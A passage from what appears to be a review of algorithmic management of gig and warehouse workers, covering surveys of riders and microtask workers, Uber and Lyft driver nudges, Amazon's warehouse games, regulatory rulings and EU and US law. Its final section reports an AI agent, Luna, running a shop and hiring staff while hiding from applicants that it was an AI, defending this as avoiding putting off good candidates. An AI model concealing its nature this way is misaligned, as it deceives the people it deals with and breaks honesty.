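In a survey of the riders who stayed, those under tight control would report less desire to quit, even though tight control had driven away ten times as many people as looser control.

All four explanations could be partly true. The study's figures most strongly support the overlap with trust. Selection could matter just as much, but nobody can tell from the answers of riders who stayed.

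### Feeling like a tool

Another survey shows some of this selection happening. For *Organizational dehumanization and gig workers' outcomes*, Ying, He and colleagues (2026) sent three weekly questionnaires to married delivery and ride-hailing workers in China. They received 396 valid responses in the first week and 291 in the third. Workers who dropped out had agreed more strongly with statements such as "My platform considers me as a tool to use for its own ends" (4.06 on average, against 3.67 for those who stayed). They did not necessarily leave their jobs, but the difference shows that a survey can lose unhappier workers within two weeks.

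Among workers who stayed in the survey, those who felt more strongly that they were treated as a tool also tended to report more psychological distress (a correlation of 0.52). The researchers measured distress with questions such as how often everything had felt like an effort in the past week. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 67% of workers who felt more dehumanised than average would also be more distressed than average, compared with 33% of other workers. Distressed workers were less likely to be flourishing, meaning that their lives were going well overall, and were less committed to good service.

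Rude customers could make a worker feel both used and distressed, so Ying and colleagues controlled for customer mistreatment, hours and time in the job. The links remained, but the researchers did not measure algorithmic management itself, and a worker might feel like a tool because of low pay or having no one to talk to.

The link with distress was weaker among workers whose families valued their work, but this explained only another 1.9% of the variation in distress. Ying and colleagues call family recognition a supplement and say the main aim should be to make platform work less dehumanising. Otherwise, workers' spouses would have to repair harm that the platform could have avoided.

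### What workers think the games are for

Workers' reactions also depend on why they think a company does something. Wu, Yan and Jiao (2026), in *Algorithmic Gamification and Gig Workers' Proactive Service Behaviour*, surveyed 392 Chinese riders, drivers and couriers in three weekly rounds. The workers' platforms all used game elements such as levels, leaderboards and order challenges, which affected how many orders workers got and how much they earned. Unlike DiDi's drivers, who signed up for a contest, these workers could rarely opt out.

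The researchers asked workers whether they thought the games were there to support them or to monitor them and get more work out of them. Many thought both, and the two beliefs had a slight positive correlation (0.18). Workers who saw more gamification were more likely to hold each belief, though the link was stronger for support (0.62) than for monitoring and extra work (0.32).

The outcome was proactive service, such as anticipating what a customer might need. Workers who rated gamification one point higher on a five-point scale rated their own proactive service half a point higher. The statistical model divides that half point as follows:

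0.50 = 0.17 (belief in support) − 0.06 (belief in control) + 0.39 (neither)

The beliefs therefore account for only about a fifth of the link. Workers rated both the games and their own service, so a tendency to agree with any statement could account for some of the rest.

Among workers who thought the algorithm unfair, gamification was linked to the belief that the platform wanted to control them (0.55). There was no clear link among workers who thought the algorithm consistent, accurate and open to appeal (0.15). Consent, which included thinking the rules fair, mattered in a similar way in Mollick and Rothbard's experiment.

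Even if the games improve service, workers may not benefit. Wu, Yan and Jiao chose service as their outcome partly because it is hard to detect and reward with algorithms. A courier who carries a heavy parcel up four flights because he believes the platform supports him has done unpaid work for it, though he may also have enjoyed helping someone.

### When the work seems pointless

Many people do online microtasks, which are jobs that last seconds or minutes, such as checking a label. *Task performance and platform commitment* (Scheel, Mendling and Schlagwein, 2025) reports on 558 microtask workers who described their tasks and motivation and rated their commitment to the platform. It also covers how much work they did and how well.

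Certain task features were associated with less amotivation, or seeing no point in the work, and workers with less amotivation performed better and were more committed. Some features were associated with more autonomous motivation, which means valuing or enjoying the work, but that motivation did not explain performance or commitment. Self-determination theory would suggest that well-designed tasks improve performance by increasing autonomous motivation.

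This differs from the pooled studies of ordinary jobs, where believing that the work matters best predicted performance. Perhaps a ten-second task offers too little for anyone to enjoy, so workers differ mainly in whether they see any reason to take care. An AI manager might then achieve more by explaining what a task is for than by adding badges. Chandler and Kapelner's trial with medical images also suggests this. But Scheel and colleagues did not assign motivation at random, and someone who keeps making mistakes may come to see the work as pointless.

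### Why asking again a week later does not settle cause

Several of these surveys asked about causes one week and effects the next. The gap makes it less likely that a single bad day will affect all of someone's answers, but it doesn't show which came first. For example, a rider might decide in January to look for another job, tell researchers in March that the algorithm is no help, and tell them two weeks later that she has thought about leaving. Her answers would follow the order the theory predicts, even though she made her decision before giving either of them.

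To detect a change, researchers would have to measure both control and turnover intention at least twice. Even then, something else could affect both. For example, if a new shopping centre brings in more orders, the algorithm will seem smarter to riders, they will earn more, and fewer will want to leave.

Workers also rated both variables in each of these relationships themselves. The researchers ran statistical checks for the resulting bias, but Wu and colleagues and Ying and colleagues both accept that it could remain. Wu and colleagues suggest combining surveys with platform records and natural experiments. Researchers could use the records to check whether the riders who said they wanted to leave actually left, and could try to contact those who did.

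### How common is it, and does it go with stress?

Official surveys cover far more people, but their estimates of how many are managed by software vary widely. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports EU-wide estimates from 14.5% to 51.3% and attributes the range to inconsistent measurement of algorithmic management. According to Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), computer programs monitor the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocate tasks to 18% and set the working hours of 10%. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) gives a similar figure for task allocation (21%) but a higher one for working hours (24%).

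The wording probably explains much of the difference on hours. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, counts any automatic allocation of rosters or shifts, but people may not think of a rota program as determining their hours. Even a simple question can be interpreted in different ways. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts both workers who say that a program does the task to "some extent" and those who say it does so to a large extent.

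The Joint Research Centre's survey also reports correlations with working conditions. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues distinguished software that directs work, for example by setting shifts or giving instructions, from software that evaluates it.

| Working condition | Correlation with direction | Correlation with evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Autonomy | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Can take breaks | −0.04 | −0.02 |
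| Working hours | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Works at night | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Income | −0.03 | −0.05 |

These correlations are tiny. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.03 means that 51% of workers with above-average algorithmic direction would have above-average stress, instead of the 50% expected with no correlation. The figures for delivery riders are far larger, partly because those surveys compare opinions with other opinions. A worker's mood affects her answer less when the question is closer to a factual one, such as whether a program sets her shifts.

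However, a Europe-wide average can hide larger differences between jobs. Conditions were clearly worse for the 2% of workers who faced every type of tracking and algorithmic management, and for the 7% who had software tracking their location and directing their work. Another 9%, typically in offices, had software that tracked and evaluated what they did on their computers, and their conditions were not significantly worse.

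In a more detailed analysis of the same survey, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) linked algorithmic management to less autonomy, fewer chances to take breaks and more stress. The links with lost discretion and more intense work were strongest when software controlled how people did their tasks and how fast. Outcomes tended to be worse when several practices were used together. The results varied widely between countries. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026) found the negative links mainly in central and eastern member states, with mostly neutral results in western ones. If the software is similar across countries, labour law, unions or the way managers use it may matter as much as the software itself.

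Eurofound found that algorithmic management was most clearly linked to health. Employees under it reported more intense work and more job strain, meaning demands that exceed their resources for meeting them. Software that monitored performance had the most consistent links with poor health and well-being. Among employees already under strain, it was linked to slightly more exhaustion, slightly more conflict between work and family, and slightly less engagement. Automatic scheduling was linked to slightly less harm for strained employees, perhaps because a predictable rota helps people plan. Automatic task allocation made no difference.

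Eurofound found monitoring the most harmful, while the Joint Research Centre's data suggest that the most harmful software is the kind that directs tasks and sets the pace. The two bodies classify the practices differently and measure different outcomes. Both results are consistent with the view that software does the most harm in jobs that are already hard. An on-screen target may be harder on a call-centre agent, who cannot put off a queue of angry customers, than on an analyst who can finish a report tomorrow.

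The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that most of these systems assist human managers, yet they still often make work more intense. In the OECD survey, 27% of managers who used such software saw inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. Those managers work for the firms that bought the software, so they have little reason to exaggerate its risks.

### Hours, accidents and injuries

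The evidence on physical harm is weaker. Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management reported more physical risks at work, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were injured more often, and some of these jobs would be dangerous even without the software.

Gig workers report long days. Workers in Ying and colleagues' survey were online for an average of 8.4 hours a day. If their hours follow a bell curve, about one in six was online for nearly 11 hours or more. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) cites an Indian survey in which 85% of gig workers reported working more than eight hours a day. These figures don't show how much the algorithm contributes to the long hours, because low pay could keep people working just as long under a human dispatcher.

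Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 gig workers in the Delhi area and Bengaluru, along with 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. The interviews suggest ways that management by software could make accidents more likely. Drivers complained that an app recorded a trip as late after five minutes, regardless of traffic, which gives them a reason to speed. One interviewee described a warehouse where the system reportedly kept enforcing targets during a flood. Software can also protect workers if the company gives it a limit to enforce. Another interviewee said that some platforms automatically log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue.

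Surveys of current workers are especially likely to undercount serious accidents, because riders in hospital are unlikely to respond. Researchers could learn more by comparing hospital or insurance records before and after a platform changed its delivery times.

### Why Indian gig workers stay

The Indian interviews also help explain why people might put up with control. For many of the 16 workers, gig work was one of few options and not their first choice. One electrician had looked for customers in person and handed out visiting cards without success. After joining a platform, he could support his family and pay off his debt. He might well report both a lot of algorithmic control and no wish to leave, but he would be staying for the income rather than because of the control.

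Other workers have some bargaining power. A stakeholder told Kumar and Narayanan that many people work on several platforms and will leave one that pays unfairly. During the researchers' fieldwork, delivery workers in Delhi switched off their apps in protest because the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. Some workers whose pay had not changed joined in. The company raised its rates and the strike ended. A survey the week before might have recorded a strong wish to leave, even though many of them wanted to stay on better terms.

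Workers struggled to understand how the apps made decisions. Most believed that people made them, such as a supervisor or "a team in Bangalore". One said that workers would not follow the maths even if the company explained it, and another had never opened the tabs showing his performance reports. This complicates the finding that transparency helps. Publishing a formula or a dashboard may not help workers who don't look at it, but a short explanation when they are penalised might. Workers also wanted to phone a person when a chatbot failed to understand a complaint about pay or a blocked account.

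Some interviewees said that orders slowed down just as a worker approached a bonus, and that workers saw this as deliberate. If it was deliberate, it would be a particularly harmful form of manipulation, because people would keep working for money that the platform did not intend to pay. But a worker who is one order short will also notice waits more, and may reach that point just as the dinner rush ends. Interviews can't show which explanation is right, but researchers could use platform records to compare waiting times for workers just below a bonus with those of others in the same place at the same time.

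### Enjoying a job and having little control over it

The Indian workers mostly described the app as a source of pressure, but many drivers elsewhere enjoy dealing with one. In *"Making Out" While Driving* (2022), management researcher Lindsey Cameron describes two games that drivers invent for themselves. Some play a relational game, in which they try to give each passenger a pleasant trip. Others play an efficiency game, in which they avoid extra effort and try to earn as much as they can for their time.

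In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), Cameron explains why drivers can feel free under close control. The app breaks the work into many small decisions, such as whether to accept a trip. Some drivers generally follow its prompts, while others try to get around them by manipulating the information the app receives. Both groups come to see themselves as skilful and put energy into work that benefits the company.

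Their enjoyment is genuine, and these games are easier to defend than the basketball contest that managers imposed on their sales staff. But the drivers' choices are narrow. They can decide whether to take the next trip, but not what share of the fare the company keeps or whether it can close their accounts. Cameron argues that the constant small choices can distract drivers from these larger problems. A driver could truthfully say in a survey that she makes dozens of decisions at work every day, even though she has no control over her share of the fare or the security of her account.

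## What journalists, regulators and courts have documented

Drivers can describe the prompts an app sends them but can seldom find out why the company designed them. Reporters can ask former managers, and authorities can demand documents and send in inspectors, so their findings are the best source on designs and internal messages that companies don't publish. But reporters look for striking stories, and authorities usually act on a complaint or an accident. Most of these sources record what a system did, what it paid and whose account it closed, and very few measure its average effect on hours, retention or welfare.

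### How Uber and Lyft kept drivers on the road

In 2017 Noam Scheiber of the New York Times investigated how Uber and Lyft used behavioural science on their drivers. Both companies treated drivers as independent contractors who chose their own hours, so they couldn't order anyone to work on a Friday night and had to persuade them instead.

An Uber driver who tried to log off might see an earnings target. Scheiber described a driver whose app showed that he was $10 short of $330, with a prompt to confirm that he wanted to go offline. The app highlighted the button for staying online. People tend to try harder as they near a goal, which psychologists call the goal-gradient effect, and this message gave the driver a goal just as he was about to stop.

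Some drivers also set themselves daily income targets, though economists disagree about how many do. Keith Chen, a former head of economic research at Uber, and Michael Sheldon found in 2016 that Uber drivers generally worked longer when pay was higher. Drivers with a fixed target would instead stop earlier, because they would reach it sooner. If most drivers don't set a target, the message introduced one.

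Uber said in its defence that drivers could stop by tapping a button and that the decision was entirely theirs. That is a fair answer to a charge of coercion, but the message, like the €150 reminder to the tired driver, gave no estimate of what the driver would earn in the next hour.

Uber also offered drivers their next trip before they had finished the current one. Scheiber compared this to Netflix automatically starting the next episode. Both rely on inertia. Drivers might naturally think about going home at the end of a trip, but by then the app had already offered them another one. Uber said the feature kept drivers busy and earning, which is a stronger defence because drivers earn nothing while they wait. However, some drivers complained that they could not stop to use the toilet, and Uber added a pause button. The company could evidently make it easier to rest while keeping the shorter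 waits.

Uber used another tactic with new drivers, many of whom left before completing the 25 rides that would earn them a signing bonus. In some cities, it began sending them encouragement, such as telling them they were almost halfway there. This also uses the goal-gradient effect, but with a real reward for drivers who reached the goal. Uber's general defence, that nobody had to keep driving, applies here too.

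Uber's data scientists noticed that drivers were much less likely to quit once they had completed 25 rides. People who dislike the work tend to leave early, so the drivers who reached 25 would have included more of those who liked it anyway. The pattern therefore doesn't show that pushing a driver to 25 rides made her more likely to stay.

Lyft tested loss aversion, which is people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. In 2013 its consultants told some new drivers that they could earn about $15 an hour more by moving from a quiet time, such as Tuesday morning, to a busy one, such as Friday night. They told others that they were losing that amount by not driving at the busy time. The loss message was more effective at getting drivers to work the busy hours, but Lyft decided not to use it. Both messages state the same fact, so a rule against false information would permit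 either.

Some male managers at Uber deceived drivers by texting them under a woman's name, such as "Laura". They did this because they found that drivers, most of whom were men, were more likely to follow suggestions that seemed to come from a woman.

Scheiber's reporting shows that the companies used or tested these methods and that at least some of the people involved understood the psychology behind them. It does not show how many extra hours most drivers worked as a result, or how many drivers were glad of the extra money.

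### From messages to individual pay offers

In 2017 most Uber drivers in the United States earned set rates per mile and per minute, with extra pay at busy times. In 2022 Uber began replacing those rates with upfront fares, where the app shows a price for each trip and the driver accepts or declines it. Uber introduced a similar system in Britain in 2023. Two drivers in the same city may also see bonuses with different targets and rewards.

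Uber says that its upfront fares do not depend on a driver's personal characteristics. In February 2024 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company could do better at directing trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour. Both statements can be true. Suppose the app has a $9 trip that most drivers would refuse, and it offers the trip first to a driver who usually accepts low fares. She will see more $9 trips than other drivers do, even though the fare for each trip does not depend on who she is.

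Outsiders find it hard to check how Uber sets pay. In 2025 Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers, who had used their legal right to ask Uber for their own data. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its typical share of the fare rose from about 25% to 29%, and the drivers' hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell. Pay also became harder to predict from the fare, which makes it harder for a driver to know whether another hour is worth it. The drivers were volunteers, and a comparison over time cannot isolate the effect of the pricing system. The figures also do not prove that Uber set pay individually.

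These changes matter for retention because a pay offer is much harder to ignore than a message. A driver who learns to dismiss messages like "$10 away from $330" still has to choose among the trips and bonuses the app selects for her.

### Amazon's warehouse games

Amazon's games were for employees, who could not simply decline the next task. In late 2017 the company began offering simple video games at one warehouse, and Engadget (2019) reported that they had reached five warehouses in the United States and Britain. A small screen at each workstation showed the worker's progress as a game. In MissionRacer, a car moved around a track as the worker sorted products into the right boxes. Other games included PicksInSpace, Dragon Duel and CastleCrafter.

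NDTV published an employee's account of workers racing each other to finish game tasks, which also meant moving more real goods onto trucks. Another employee said people at one warehouse used their high scores to press managers for more Swag Bucks, a company currency that buys Amazon-branded clothing and stickers. This is a rare case of workers using a game to their own advantage, although they gained merchandise rather than wages.

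Amazon later expanded the programme, under the name FC Games, to warehouses in at least 20 American states. Players could win virtual pets. The company said that employees enjoyed having the option and could switch games, play anonymously or not play at all. Supply Chain Dive reported that some workers liked the distraction from repetitive tasks, while their advocates worried about constant monitoring.

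Playing was voluntary, but managers monitored workers' speed and accuracy whether or not they played, so someone who ignored the game still had to pick items fast enough to satisfy them. Faster players might also have led managers to expect more from everyone. Nobody outside Amazon has published a trial of the games, so it is unknown whether they raised speed for more than a few weeks or affected injuries. The basketball game that managers imposed on sales staff did not increase sales, but that result may not apply to warehouse workers, who have a simpler way to raise their scores because they can just move faster.

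A fair test would give the games to randomly chosen workstations and record injuries, breaks and boredom as well as speed. If Amazon also promised not to raise its targets during the trial, the workers could treat the games as entertainment without worrying that a good score would lead to a higher target next month.

### Lyft's earnings "guarantees"

In October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Lyft over how the company advertised drivers' pay. Stempel reported in *Lyft to pay $2.1 million fine to settle US charges* that Lyft ran the advertisements in 2021 and 2022, during a driver shortage it internally called a "supply crunch".

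The advertisements offered up to $33 an hour in Atlanta and $43 in Los Angeles. According to the FTC's complaint, these figures reflected what the best-paid fifth of drivers earned and exceeded most drivers' earnings by as much as 30%. They also included tips, which many people would expect to get on top of an hourly rate.

Lyft's earnings guarantees could mislead drivers about what they would gain by continuing to work. One promised $975 for 45 rides in a weekend. A driver who earned $900 from those 45 rides might have expected another $975, but Lyft would have added only the missing $75. If she had earned $1,000, Lyft would have added nothing. Many drivers complained that they had understood the guarantee as a bonus.

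This is much worse than an arbitrary target at log-off. A driver who gave up her Sunday to complete the last 15 rides was working for money she was never going to get, and she could have found out only by reading the terms closely or finishing the rides.

The FTC alleged that Lyft's claims about driver earnings violated Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, and that Lyft continued making them after a formal warning that such claims were unlawful. Lyft agreed to pay a $2.1 million penalty, base its earnings claims on what drivers typically earn, have evidence for them, and exclude tips from hourly figures. It also agreed to explain clearly that its earnings guarantees pay only the difference between what a driver earns and the guaranteed amount. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) records that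 Lyft neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The commissioners approved the case by three votes to two.

The settlement covered what Lyft told drivers, so the company could still offer a guarantee of the same amount with the same 45-ride threshold. If Lyft described it honestly, the guarantee might still keep people driving all weekend, but they would know what it offered.

### Foodinho's scores and account closures

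Foodinho, the Glovo group's Italian delivery company, used a score to decide which riders got first choice of shifts. Riders earned more points for making more deliveries and for working on evenings, weekends and holidays, in a system much like the one that gave priority to drivers on Platform X. Economists studying Platform X asked how much such a score is worth, while Italian authorities asked which riders are unable to earn the points and what a rider can do when the software makes a mistake.

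Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, ruled in 2021 on both this "excellence system" and Jarvis, the software that assigned orders. It found that the automated processing shut some riders out of work. It applied Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires companies that make significant decisions about people by purely automated means to let those people reach a human, give their side and contest the result. Foodinho had not done so. The authority fined it €2.6 million, according to *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Portolano Cavallo.

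In 2023 a court in Palermo, applying discrimination law, ruled that the points system disadvantaged disabled riders, older riders and those with particular family circumstances (ANSA, 2023). For example, a single mother who cannot ride on Saturday nights would get a worse choice of shifts, even if she delivers as well as anyone else on other days. In a similar case in 2020, a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Neither ruling depended on the average effect on riders' income.

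A second investigation of Foodinho began after a rider died during a delivery. Italian media reported that the rider, Sebastian Galassi, was sent an automatic message closing his account the day after the accident. One message is not enough to judge how often the company's software went wrong, but the decision by Garante Privacy (2024) describes several inspections by Italy's financial police, who examined a system that processed the data of more than 35,000 riders.

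They found that the company sent standard messages when it closed or blocked riders' accounts, without telling riders they could contest the decision. It still had not provided proper human intervention. According to Eurofound (2024), the company collected location data while riders were off duty and the app was running in the background, and shared some of it with other companies. These practices broke the GDPR and an Italian law on monitoring workers remotely.

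The authority fined Foodinho €5 million, or about €140 per rider. It ordered the company to rewrite its messages, have trained staff check the algorithm's decisions, show riders when GPS is on, and switch it off when the app is in the background. Foodinho also had to prevent customer ratings from leading to discrimination. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the company did not contest these measures, paid a reduced fine and got another 90 days to make the changes.

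The order lets Foodinho reward riders for working at busy times, but riders must be able to challenge how the system uses their score. Having to defend individual decisions gives a company a reason to choose rules it can explain.

### Uber's account closures and pay system

Drivers also took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. In the first case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Software flagged suspicious activity, and Uber said two employees from its risk team then made the final decision.

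BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the April 2023 appeal ruling, explains why the court did not accept this for three of the drivers. Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, or that anyone had contacted the drivers. But it had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account, so the court accepted that a human was probably involved in that decision.

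The court applied Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. It found that the human review of the three drivers' cases was hardly more than "a purely symbolic act". Under the ruling, having an employee click "approve" is not enough human oversight if she can't change the result or never hears the driver's side.

Uber also had to explain the decisions. It argued that explaining them would reveal trade secrets and help people get around its fraud checks, but the court ruled that refusing completely was disproportionate. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

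A linked case is more relevant to motivation and retention because it concerned pay and work allocation. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's reasoning that dynamic pricing consists of "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" for a driver's income. Any one pricing decision may be trivial, but together these decisions affect drivers considerably. The court told Uber to explain how it used personal data and profiling to set pay and assign trips. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber had a month to provide the drivers' data, and that PDF files did not count as the machine-readable format the law requires.

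The same reasoning could apply to bonuses. Giving a €10 bonus to one rider but not another is hardly a significant decision, but a year of such offers could be. A court would still have to decide that. The Amsterdam ruling did not order Uber to pay everyone the same.

Uber maintained that humans had reviewed the account closures, and said the ruling concerned only a few drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for automated decisions about drivers. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL says no human took part when Uber temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or blocked or permanently removed them for low ratings.

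The violations took place from 2018 to 2022, according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Uber says it ended those policies years ago and now provides human review and appeals. It plans to appeal the fine.

Mistaken account closures may be fairly common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), by two Human Rights Watch researchers, describes the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those had later been cleared of wrongdoing. That would be roughly 15 of every 100 respondents, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. Drivers in a dozen countries also told Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing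 might hurt their ratings and put their accounts at risk. The threat of losing an account can therefore keep people working even when the platform sends no message urging them to continue.

### What EU law forbids

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm test, covers AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

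The AI Act probably does not prohibit a trick that keeps someone working a little longer, though philosophers can condemn it as manipulation. If an app invents a surge in demand and a rider stays out for another 30 minutes, the message is deceptive, but the harm may be too small. A regulator would have a much better case if the app did this every night to exhausted riders and some of them crashed. The ban on exploiting vulnerability might also apply to a company that aimed its bonuses at drivers in severe financial difficulty. No ruling has yet settled how the Act's bans apply to messages that keep people at work.

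The Act also bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use software to infer from an agent's voice that she is losing enthusiasm, but the ban does not cover software that infers this from her written messages. On platforms, the Platform Work Directive's broader ban on processing emotional data also covers written messages.

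The Act classes software as high-risk if it allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitors and evaluates them. Employers will have to arrange human oversight of this software and tell workers in advance that it will be used, among other duties. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for these systems, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

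The Platform Work Directive comes closest to regulating retention tactics directly. It forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on platform workers or endanger their safety or health. The ban requires no proof of deception or significant harm, so it could cover a truthful countdown or a nightly appeal from a rider's team. But the directive does not define undue pressure, so courts will have to decide which tactics qualify.

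This rule protects only people with an employment relationship, and platforms class many of their workers as self-employed. The directive tries to address this by presuming that someone is an employee if the platform controls her work, unless the company can prove otherwise. A genuinely self-employed rider is not protected from undue pressure, but the rules on data, explanations and human review still apply to her.

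Those rules require platforms to tell workers how automated systems affect their pay and assignments, and to have a human decide whether to suspend or remove someone. Workers can also take their ratings and other data with them when they leave. That should make it easier to switch platforms, but not by much if other companies ignore the ratings. The directive covers only platforms, so most warehouse and office staff will have to rely on other laws.

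Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed laws by 1 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

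The delay matters because a worker generally can't sue a private company under a directive until her country passes a law applying it. A rider in Milan can therefore use the new rules, while a rider in Berlin still depends mainly on the GDPR and existing German law. The European Commission can take late governments to court, as it has over earlier directives. On deadline day, The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the Commission was urging governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively".

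### American rules

The United States has no comparable federal law on algorithmic management. The FTC can act against deception, as it did with Lyft, and ordinary discrimination and wage laws still apply when an employer uses software. States have added rules on particular problems.

Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and has banned quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it did not have fixed quotas. Such laws could limit the targets behind a warehouse game, but they do not regulate the game itself.

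Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and has required employers to tell people when they use AI for such decisions. Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by high-risk AI in 2024, but legislators then postponed its start. California's privacy rules will go further on disclosure from January 2027, when businesses must notify people before using automated technology in place of human judgment for significant decisions, including those about pay and bonuses.

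Washington and Colorado give ride-hailing drivers ways to challenge a deactivation, and Colorado also requires companies to show drivers what the passenger paid. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have restricted employers' reliance on automated systems when disciplining or dismissing workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Which tactics the rules reach

The table shows how these rules apply to the main tactics. The entries on the Platform Work Directive assume that a country has put it into national law.

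| Tactic | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary earnings target at log-off | Possibly undue pressure, if the worker is a platform's employee | Generally allowed if the figures are true |
| False promise about pay | AI Act ban if an AI system makes it and significant harm is likely, and national laws on deception | FTC can act |
| Bonus set for one worker | Platforms must explain how automated systems affect pay, but offers may differ | Discrimination law, with notice in California from 2027 |
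| Priority for those who work certain hours | Platforms must explain it, and courts can find it discriminatory | Discrimination law |
| Inferring emotion from voice or face | Banned at work, with medical and safety exceptions | No general federal ban |
| Optional game at work | Allowed, subject to health and safety law | Allowed, though some states restrict quotas |
| Automated account closure | A human must decide | Some states let drivers challenge it |

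The rules are strongest where a company lies about money or closes a worker's account, because a regulator can point to a false figure or a particular decision. They are weaker when a company persuades workers with true information. Lyft could legally tell an American driver that she was losing $15 an hour by not working on Friday night, if the figure was accurate. In Europe, it would matter whether she was an employee and whether a court considered the message undue pressure.

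The rules would be even harder to enforce against an app that sends accurate pay forecasts only on busy nights. The FTC can treat a misleading omission as deception, and a European labour inspector might call the practice undue pressure. But to discover it, either would need records of the forecasts the app did not send.

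## Language models as managers

Most of the systems described so far choose from options people set for them, such as a bonus or one of three messages. A language model can write its own messages, draw up its own staff rules and interview applicants by phone. Since April 2026, one has managed the staff of a shop in San Francisco. The company behind it told it to run a profitable shop, not to keep people working for as long as possible, so the shop shows what a general-purpose model does with employees by default.

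Evidence about what a model might learn if a company trained it to keep people engaged comes from other research, on simulated users and chatbot companions. Those experiments measured approval, time spent chatting and people's wish to stop using an app. None of this work measured how long employees stay in a job or whether they are better off.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs is a start-up that tests AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks. It signed a three-year lease on a shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's language model Claude, chose the stock of books, candles and games, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

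The staff are legally employed by Andon Labs. Fortune (2026) reports that they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which it added "For now." The shop is therefore a mild test of AI management, because its workers can ignore a foolish instruction without risking their wages, unlike a rider who relies on an app for her next order.

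It is hard to tell how much Luna does by itself. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote 13 days after the opening that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. The Next Web reports that every important decision had followed a human prompt. Both can be true if Luna was counting small decisions, such as ordering greeting cards.

Much of what is known about Luna's work comes from Andon Labs. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. Andon Labs makes money by finding faults in AI agents, so even an embarrassing story advertises its work. This may affect which stories the company tells, though it doesn't make them false.

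### Hiring without mentioning the AI

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when they asked. Luna said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because doing so would confuse people and put off good applicants.

Luna hid from applicants that it was an AI as a way to fill the jobs, though its instruction to make a profit didn't call for this. A program scored on riders' hours could similarly end up sending false messages about demand. By Luna's own explanation, its tactic works only while applicants don't know they are dealing with an AI, so it fails the first of the four working questions. Applicants could have found out by asking, but few people would think to ask whether an interviewer is human.

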